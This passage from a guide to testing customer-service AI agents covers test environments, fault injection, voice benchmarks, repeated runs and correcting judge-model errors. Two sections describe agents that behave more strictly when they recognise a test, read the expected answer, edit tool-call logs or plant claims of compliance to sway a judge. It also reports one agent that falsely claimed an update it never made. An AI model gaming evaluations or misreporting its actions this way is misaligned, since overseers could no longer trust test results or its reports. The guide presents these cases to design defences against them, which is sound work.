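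Resetting the state before each run prevents this, even if the previous run crashed halfway. Cleaning up afterwards protects others who use the same services, such as a colleague whose tests share the calendar. CTG, the test generator by Rapisarda and colleagues, cleans up after each conversation, but the tester has to write the cleaning routine for each chatbot, and anything the routine doesn't cover stays behind. Loading a fresh copy of the whole database, as τ-bench does, is safer when the database is small enough to copy.

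Testers also need to clear the memory of an assistant that remembers customers between conversations before each run. Otherwise, if it has noted that a customer asked for a refund and was refused, the next run will test how it handles a repeated request instead of a first one.

### Stand-ins and deliberate faults

A refund test shouldn't move real money, so the tester replaces the payment service with a stand-in (also called a mock or test double), a program that responds in its place. The simplest stand-in gives a fixed reply to each request. A better one keeps its own data, so a booking the assistant cancels is still canceled when the assistant checks it again.

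A stand-in can mislead when it differs from the real service. τ²-bench's cancellation tool doesn't check the rules, and the policy requires the agent to check them itself. If the airline's real tool rejects forbidden refunds, a test with a stand-in like τ²-bench's will report refunds that no customer could get. It is worse if the stand-in rejects forbidden refunds but the real tool pays them, because the test won't reveal those payments. The airline can look for these differences by occasionally sending the same requests to the stand-in and to a test account on the real service.

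The stand-in also needs the same written description as the real tool. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that an agent's reasoning depends on its tools' descriptions as well as their results. An agent might skip a lookup tool with a vague description, even if the tool works perfectly.

Real services also fail, and a stand-in can fail on purpose, which testers call fault injection. Huo and colleagues list three kinds of fault: a tool takes too long to answer, a service is unreachable, or the structure of its data changes. In the refund test, they could look like this:

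- The fare lookup times out. The assistant should try again or tell the customer that it can't check the fare at the moment.
- The booking system renames the field for the purchase date. The assistant should notice that it doesn't have the date, and not make one up.
- A customer is entitled to a refund, and the refund tool pays it but loses the connection before confirming. An assistant that simply calls the tool again may pay twice.

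The first fault needs a careful oracle. If the assistant guesses that the ticket is non-refundable, it leaves the booking alone and gives the right reason by chance, so it passes every check designed for the normal case. A second test with the same fault but a ticket bought this morning would expose the guess.

Injected faults are easier to study than real outages because the stand-in can be set to fail on the first call and work on the second in every run. Few teams seem to inject faults. According to Huo and colleagues, agent frameworks rarely let developers do so, and only about 7% to 8% of the tests in open-source agent projects cover qualities such as security, performance or resilience. Most of those tests cover security.

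Some assistants also rely on other agents, which can fail. Masserini (2026), in *Multi-Level Testing of Conversational AI Systems*, plans to insert mock agents into such systems to create errors and rare situations. The paper is a research plan, so it doesn't yet show how many faults the method finds.

### When the customer can act too

In most of the tests so far, only the assistant can change anything. But a real customer may cancel the booking in the airline's app during the conversation. A final-state check would then fail an assistant that did nothing wrong, unless the test also records who made the change.

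τ²-bench added this kind of shared control with 114 tasks about phone problems. The agent has 13 tools for customer accounts, and the simulated customer has 30 for a mock phone. In one task, the phone has no service because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent can't touch the phone, so it has to talk the customer through the repair. The customer's tools return what the phone would actually show, such as "No Signal" after the customer turns off airplane mode but before reseating the card.

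Barres and colleagues built the tasks from small parts. Each part has one function that creates a problem, another that solves it, and a third that checks the result, for example that the phone is connected. A program combined the parts into 2,285 tasks, from which the researchers chose the 114. The program also confirmed that each problem persists until every step of the solution is complete. An agent that does nothing can't pass a task built this way, but it can pass the many τ-bench airline tasks whose right outcome is an unchanged database.

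To measure how much harder the customer's involvement made the tasks, the researchers also ran them without a customer, giving the agent control of the phone. With a customer, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks, 18 percentage points fewer than without one, and o4-mini solved 42%, 25 points fewer. A test that gave the agent all the tools would therefore have made both models look much better at technical support than they were.

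Shared control may not explain the whole drop. When there was no customer, the agent received a ticket that summarized the problem and said what would count as success, but it had to work these out itself when there was a customer. Both models are from early 2025, so the gap may be quite different for current models.

The simulated customer also made fewer mistakes in the more realistic environment. Human reviewers found mistakes by the simulated customer in 16% of the phone conversations, compared with 40% for retail and 47% for airline. Mistakes that made the task impossible occurred in 6% of phone conversations, 12% of retail and 13% of airline. Barres and colleagues attribute this to the tools, because a customer who can read the phone's status has less to invent. The airline's simulated customer could likewise have a tool that shows the booking as it appears in the app.

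### The same tasks in text and speech

Phone calls add problems that a typed test can't show. In an example from Sierra's τ³-Bench announcement, a customer says "yes" to confirm a cancellation, but background noise drowns out the answer, so the agent keeps asking.

In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such problems on 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks that already existed in text. They ran each task in two kinds of spoken call. In clean calls, the simulated customer had an American accent and never interrupted, and the only distortion was the sound quality of a phone line. Realistic calls added varied accents, background noise, muffled or missing sound, coughs, interruptions, and remarks to someone else in the room.

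They made these messy calls repeatable by dividing them into 200-millisecond slices. Both sides send sound for every slice, so they can talk at the same time. The call's clock stops between slices, which gives the language model playing the customer time to decide whether to interrupt. A fixed seed (a starting number for the random choices) keeps the schedule of effects such as noise and lost sound the same in every run, though the language models' output still varies.

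| System | Text | Clean speech | Realistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 85% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1, without reasoning | 54% | – | – |
| xAI voice agent | – | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI voice agent | – | 49% | 35% |
| Google voice agent | – | 31% | 26% |

In realistic speech, the voice agents' success rates were only 30% to 45% of GPT-5's in text. The plain-language summary published with *τ-Voice* attributes this gap largely to voice itself, but the comparison doesn't establish that, because GPT-5 is a different model from the voice agents and can reason at length before it answers. On the telecom tasks, xAI's agent scored 58% in clean speech, well above GPT-4.1's 34% in text, so hearing can't be the only difficulty. The drop from clean to realistic speech is better evidence of the environment's effect, because the agent stays the same. It was 5 points for Google's agent and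 12 to 14 for the other two.

The researchers then added the difficulties one at a time on the 114 retail tasks.

| Retail calls | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| With interruptions and other turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| With all of these | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Accents hurt xAI's agent badly but hardly affected Google's, which had more trouble with turn-taking. An airline that tested only with noise would have missed each of the three agents' worst problem. Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, since a score near 50% on 114 tasks has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. xAI's agent did better with all the difficulties combined than with accents alone. Ray and colleagues suggest that the other difficulties partly compensated for the accents,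 but chance seems at least as likely.

Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls on tasks that had usually succeeded in an easier condition. They blamed the agent for 79% of the failures that appeared in clean speech and 90% of those that appeared only in realistic speech. Agents often failed to identify the customer because they misheard a name or email address, even when the customer spelled it out, which blocked every later step. They also made mistakes unrelated to sound, such as when one agent said it had updated a shipping address without calling any tool.

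Some problems affect the conversation more than the database. OpenAI's agent ignored only 6% of the sounds and remarks that needed no response, such as a cough or an "mm-hmm". In the refund test, an agent like this might stop explaining the 24-hour limit when the customer says "mm-hmm" and never finish the explanation.

The simulated calls are still easier than real ones. The simulated customer is more patient than real people and has a perfect memory. The accents come from synthetic voices, so Ray and colleagues treat the accent results as indicative only. The simulated customer also receives the agent's words as text, so it would understand even a mumbled refusal. The reviewers could understand the agent in all 91 calls, which suggests that using text made little difference here.

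A judge that reads only a transcript can similarly miss what was said. Microsoft's *Audio Evaluation for Voice Agents* (November 2026) introduces tools that assess the recording itself, because a transcript can look complete even when transcription has changed or dropped words. If transcription turns the assistant's "can't" into "can", the judge will fail a correct refusal.

Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that the best voice agent score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, which is about 79% of the best text score. Most of the increase came from one xAI model, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, which reasons before it acts. This is another sign that much of the original gap between voice and text had little to do with sound.

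*OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* cites a lower score for the same model, 52.1%, from tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 at 39.8%. It isn't clear why the first model's two scores differ by 15 points, but an airline should compare voice agents only on scores from the same tester and set-up. The overall score can also hide how well a model does on the tasks a particular business needs. GPT-Realtime-2 scored lower overall but came first on the airline tasks, with 63%.

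Newer results don't continue this series. Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, a ranking of speech models, now uses a second version of the benchmark. Riley (2026) reports on the news site SiliconANGLE that Grok Voice 3.0 beat OpenAI's and Google's models on a speech-to-speech index, but that result isn't a τ-Voice score.

### When the assistant recognizes the test

An agent built on a language model may be able to tell a test from real use. τ²-bench contains several clues: the policy gives a date in 2024, the customers are fictional, and the tasks are public, so a newer model may have seen them in training. If an agent follows the rules more strictly when it suspects a test, its pass rate will overstate how well it follows them with customers. More tests of the same kind won't correct this, because they contain the same clues.

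An airline can check its test environment by mixing test conversations with real ones and prompting the model behind the assistant to identify the tests. If the model does no better than chance, the environment probably contains few clues that it is a test. If the model does better, the airline still has to find out whether recognizing a test changes the assistant's behavior. It could compare how often the assistant grants forbidden refunds in tests and in real conversations with similar bookings. A more realistic environment reduces the clues, but only records of real use can show whether the test results hold there.

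### Keeping the oracle out of reach

An agent that can see the right answer doesn't have to work it out. Barres and colleagues gave agents the exact sequence of tool calls that would solve each task, and both models they tested this way scored higher than under normal conditions. A target state left in a folder the agent can read could also raise its score without making it better at handling refunds.

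Letting the assistant change the evidence used to grade it is as bad as letting it read the expected answer. If the assistant can edit the log of tool calls, it can remove the call that issued a refund. If a judge model reads the conversation, a sentence from the assistant such as "this reply complies with the policy" might influence the verdict.

The program that decides the verdict should therefore run separately from the assistant under test, with its own copy of the starting data and access rights that the assistant doesn't have. It should record tool calls where they arrive instead of relying on the assistant's account of them. The judge's instructions should tell it to treat everything in the transcript as evidence and never as instructions. To check this, the tester can take a conversation with a known failure, add a sentence that claims success, and see whether the verdict changes.

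## How many runs, and how accurate a verdict, does a test need?

Even in a fixed environment, the refund test may pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Testers call a test flaky if its verdict changes when nobody has changed the software. Flakiness in ordinary programs usually indicates a weakness in the test or its environment, but with a language-model agent it may come from the agent itself.

### Why the same test passes and fails

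A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally choosing at random among the likely ones. Each choice affects all the later ones, so a small difference can grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes a coding agent that twice tried to add a function to the web framework Django. Its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", which led to different first searches. The first run put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded.

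Both runs used temperature zero, which should rule out random choices. Replies can still differ because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the arithmetic can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that a graphics processor gets exactly the same result each time it repeats one multiplication on the same data. But a server handles several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic, so the reply to the airline's customer can depend on how busy the server is.

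According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical prompts produced 80 different replies by default, but the same reply every time when the software kept the order fixed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that fixing the order caused a slowdown of 61.5% in Thinking Machines' version and about 34% in LMSYS's own.

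The rest of the test also adds variation. The simulated customer may accept the refusal in one run and plead in the next. The judge model may pass a conversation and later fail the same one. The provider of the agent's model may also update that model without notice.

A tester can partly separate these causes. Sending one saved conversation to the judge ten times shows how much the judge varies by itself. If the results of many tests shift at once, a change in the service is a more likely cause than chance. In *AgentLens* (2026), five identical runs of a coding agent gave slightly different overall scores. Whether the agent completed its tasks accounted for 60.5% of that variation, and the judge's scores contributed less.

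### One stable answer or an estimated rate

Some testers hold that a test must give a stable verdict, because a developer who sees a failure needs to know whether the latest change caused it. If tests also fail by chance, developers get used to rerunning them until they pass and can miss a real fault. Huo and colleagues describe how hard it is to tell a real defect from a sampling artifact or a temporary condition in the environment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a precedent from safety-critical engineering, where flight software must behave the same way every time.

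The opposing view is that a test of an agent estimates a rate. Suppose the airline's assistant wrongly grants one refund request in 50. A single run will pass 98% of the time, and someone who then repeats the test with all the same random choices will always get a pass, even though the assistant still wrongly grants refunds.

I think the second view is right about the assistant, and the first is right about the test equipment around it. A fixed database and a repeatable judge remove variation unrelated to the assistant. Replaying the exact same reply also helps with debugging, but it covers only one wording of one request. A customer who adds a comma may get a different reply.

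Setting the temperature to zero to stabilize results also has risks. DeepSWE-preview, one of the coding agents Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0 point in both cases. An airline that tests at zero but serves customers at a higher temperature may therefore get a misleading pass rate and no steadier results.

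### From several runs to one verdict

Testers still have to turn a rate into a decision. Dobslaw and colleagues distinguish an atomic oracle, which judges a single run, from an aggregated oracle, which combines the results of several runs of the same test into one verdict. The open-source tools they examined in 2025 could repeat a test but treated each run as a separate outcome.

How to combine runs depends on the requirement. Dobslaw and colleagues give the example of a reply that must follow a particular data format because another program will read it, where one violation in any run should fail the test. For politeness, they suggest that a majority of polite runs could be enough. In the refund test, a single unauthorized refund should also mean failure, since correctly refusing the next customer doesn't recover the money. A majority rule is suitable for a slightly curt tone, but probably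 not for an insult.

Both rules need to specify the number of runs. An assistant that wrongly refunds 2% of requests will pass a strict test of ten runs 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), but a strict test of 100 runs only 13% of the time. The tester needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong refund. More runs make a strict test harder to pass but a majority verdict more stable. If the assistant is polite in 60% of conversations, a majority of five runs will be polite 68% of the time, and a majority of 51 runs about 93% of the time.

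The rule must also cover runs without a verdict. *ARIA* (2026) describes a language-model agent that tests car infotainment systems, and repeats six of its tests five times each. The verdicts rarely contradicted each other, but some runs ended in an error before producing a verdict. Suppose ten runs of a refund test give seven passes, one failure and two inconclusive results. The pass rate is 70% if the tester counts the inconclusive runs as failures and 88% if the tester drops them. Dropping them is risky because long, difficult conversations are more likely to break off.

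### The chance of passing every time

The usual measure of repeated success is pass^k, the chance of passing all of k independent runs. The simplest way to measure it would be to do k runs many times over, but Yao and colleagues estimate it from a single set of n runs, of which c passed. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k of the n runs, where C(n,k) = n! / (k!(n−k)!). In C(c,k) of these choices, every run is a pass. The estimate for one test is therefore

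pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

and the score for a whole test suite is the average over its tests.

Suppose the refund test passes in 6 of 8 runs:

| k | Calculation | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/8 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 15/28 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 15/70 | 0.21 |

Raising 0.75 to the fourth power would give 0.32 instead of 0.21. This shortcut overestimates on average because it in effect allows the same successful run to be counted more than once.

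Coding benchmarks often use pass@k instead, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. This makes sense if a program can check each attempt and keep the one that works. A customer-service agent can't choose its best reply this way, and customers can call again after a refusal. If the agent correctly refuses a forbidden refund in 6 of 8 runs, a customer who asks four times has about a 79% chance of getting it at least once.

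Two assistants can have the same average pass rate but fail in different ways. If one always passes half the tests and always fails the rest, its pass^1 and pass^4 are both 50%. If the other passes each test half the time, its pass^1 is also 50%, but its pass^4 is about 6%. The first assistant has particular faults that a developer can look for, while the second could fail on any test.

### Single and repeated success in 2026

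*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 97 banking tasks that require them to search roughly 700 documents for policies, products and even the names of tools. GPT-5.2 with command-line access had the highest single-run score, 25.5%. It passed 16.8% of tasks twice in a row, 11.9% three times and 9.3% four times. The simulated customer's mistakes explain few of the failures, since reviewers found one that could prevent success in only 4 of the 194 conversations they checked.

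If every task had the same 25.5% chance, only 0.4% would pass four times in a row. The agent's successes were therefore concentrated in a few tasks that it handled fairly dependably. GPT-5.2 with a different search tool scored slightly lower on single runs (24.7%) but higher on passing all four (13.4%), so which set-up came first depended on the measure. The four-run gap is 13 tasks against 9, which could easily be chance.

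Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) gives later scores. GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of tasks on a single run and 20.6% on all four runs. Sierra compares the 20.6% with 9.3% from March, but the best four-run score in March was 13.4%. Sierra also gave the newer models several search tools at once, so part of the improvement may come from the set-up.

The gap also appears outside banking. The table adds two coding agents from Bjarnason and colleagues and a result from *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), which tests agents on Chinese chess.

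| Task | System | One run | Every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking service (Shi and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% of 4 |
| Banking service (Sierra) | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% of 4 |
| Fixing software (Bjarnason and colleagues) | DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 15.5% of 5 |
| Fixing software (Bjarnason and colleagues) | Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 49.1% of 5 |
| Chinese chess (*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.1% | 5.9% of 3 |

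In the last column, "9.3% of 4" means that 9.3% of tasks passed in all four runs.

It is less clear whether better models close the gap. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared two models at finding the root causes of faults, with three runs per case. Its results suggest that a better model mainly improves reliability. The stronger model solved only 2 to 7 percentage points more cases at least once, but the share of cases solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% with the weaker model to 7–8% with the stronger one.

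Rabanser and colleagues were more pessimistic after running 15 models five times on each of 26 airline tasks and 165 general-assistant tasks. Outcomes remained inconsistent even for the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that passed. Four passes in five runs score 0.36, while either five passes or five failures score 1. An assistant that grants a forbidden refund in every run therefore gets a perfect consistency score, so some of the smaller models' high scores may come from failing the same tasks every time.

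### How many runs a comparison needs

An airline usually wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one. Bjarnason and colleagues ran six coding agents ten times each on 500 tasks, at two temperature settings. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so if each version is run only once, a 3-point improvement may be due to chance.

The number of full runs needed for each version follows from a standard formula:

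n ≈ 15.7 σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect. The factor 15.7 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. With a typical σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each version, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

These figures assume 500 tasks. A suite of 50 similar tests has about ten times the variance, so detecting a 2-point improvement would take nearly 90 runs of each version. The total number of conversations is the same either way, but adding tests is usually better than adding runs because it also covers more situations.

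Small suites are especially poor at measuring repeated success. In the Chinese chess study, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass^3 of zero on about half of the random sets of ten positions, although its pass^3 on all 119 positions was 5.9%.

### When most alarms are false

We have assumed so far that every verdict is correct, but a judge model gets some wrong. The effect of these errors depends heavily on how rare real failures are.

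Suppose the airline runs 1,000 refund conversations, of which 20 are real failures. The judge catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 3% of good conversations, which would be respectable next to the measured accuracy of many judges. The results are:

| | Judge fails it | Judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 real failures | 16 | 4 |
| 980 good conversations | about 29 | about 951 |

Only 16 of about 45 fail verdicts, roughly 35%, are correct. If the assistant were much worse, with 200 real failures, the same judge would produce 160 correct fail verdicts and 24 false ones, so 87% would be correct. So as the assistant improves, a developer spends more time on conversations with nothing wrong in them.

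Repeated runs make this worse. With this judge, a flawless assistant has only a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of passing a strict ten-run test, because a false alarm on any run fails it. A test that fails on a single violation therefore needs an oracle that almost never raises false alarms, such as a final-state check with a correct target state.

### Correcting the pass rate

The judge's errors also distort the measured pass rate. In the example, 98% of conversations should pass, but the judge passes only about 95.5% of them. If the airline knows how often the judge errs, it can correct the measured rate.

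Let p be the true pass rate, a the share of good runs that the judge passes, and b the share of bad runs that it passes. The observed pass rate q combines the two:

q = pa + (1 − p)b

Solving for p gives

p = (q − b) / (a − b)

In the example, a is 0.97, b is 0.20 and q is 0.9546, so p = 0.7546 / 0.77 = 0.98. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models used as judges.

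Measuring a and b requires labeling some runs by hand, including both good runs, to measure a, and bad runs, to measure b. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge passes 90% of good runs, 30% of bad ones and 30% of the runs under test. About 200 labeled runs, half good and half bad, then narrow the 95% confidence interval to plus or minus 5 percentage points.

An even split isn't always best. When most runs pass, errors on good runs have more influence on the result, so Lee and colleagues recommend labeling more of those. For the refund example, their rule gives about eight good runs for every bad one. With 178 good and 22 bad runs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

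[q(1 − q)/1,000 + p²a(1 − a)/178 + (1 − p)²b(1 − b)/22] / (a − b)²

This gives a margin of about 3.6 points on either side of 98%, so the airline couldn't tell whether its assistant fails on 2% of requests, 5% or none.

Labeling 200 randomly chosen conversations and ignoring the judge would give a margin of about 1.9 points. Lee and colleagues show that this is a general problem when the true pass rate is close to 0 or 1. Even with an unlimited number of judged runs, a judge that is right 90% of the time on both good and bad runs beats direct labeling only if the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. An airline would be unlikely to release an assistant that gives forbidden refunds in at least about 17% of runs. When failures are rare, the correction is worth the effort only if the judge is extremely accurate.

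### When the correction fails

The formula divides by a − b, so it breaks down when the judge passes good and bad runs about equally often. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which gives the same correction in terms of failure rates, explicitly assumes that the judge does better than random guessing. But if the judge is only slightly better than that, small errors in q, a or b still produce large errors in p.

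Too few labels of one kind can do the same. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to recommendations of items that might not exist in a catalog. One catalog had only three labels of one class, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. The refund test has this problem too, since a random sample of 200 conversations would contain about four real failures. The airline can create more failures by planting errors in good refusals, but planted errors may be easier or harder for the judge to detect than real ones.

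A less visible danger is measuring a and b on one system and reusing them for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates widened the gap to 33 points. Both confidence intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident of the wrong winner. The judge was far worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (a − b = 0.09) than for Qwen (a − b = 0.38).

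Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. If the airline's new assistant writes warmer refusals than the old one, the judge's errors may change in the same way. Fiedler therefore recommends labeling runs from every system in a comparison and reporting a and b with their confidence intervals.

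Another method avoids the division. It starts with the pass rate that people found in a labeled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's pass rates on all the runs and on that sample. A poor judge gets little weight. In the biology comparison, this method found the right winner but put the lead at 14.9 points, about three times too large. Lee and colleagues point out that the sample must have the same mix of good and bad runs as the test, so the airline can't add more failures to the sample.

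None of these methods identifies which verdicts are wrong. In the catalog study, the judge's 24 errors partly canceled out and shifted the overall rate by only 4 points. The airline needs the failed conversations to repair the assistant. Someone can read the 45 conversations that the judge flagged and find the 16 real failures. The other four failures are among the about 955 conversations that the judge passed, and a random sample of 200 of those would contain, on average, fewer than one.
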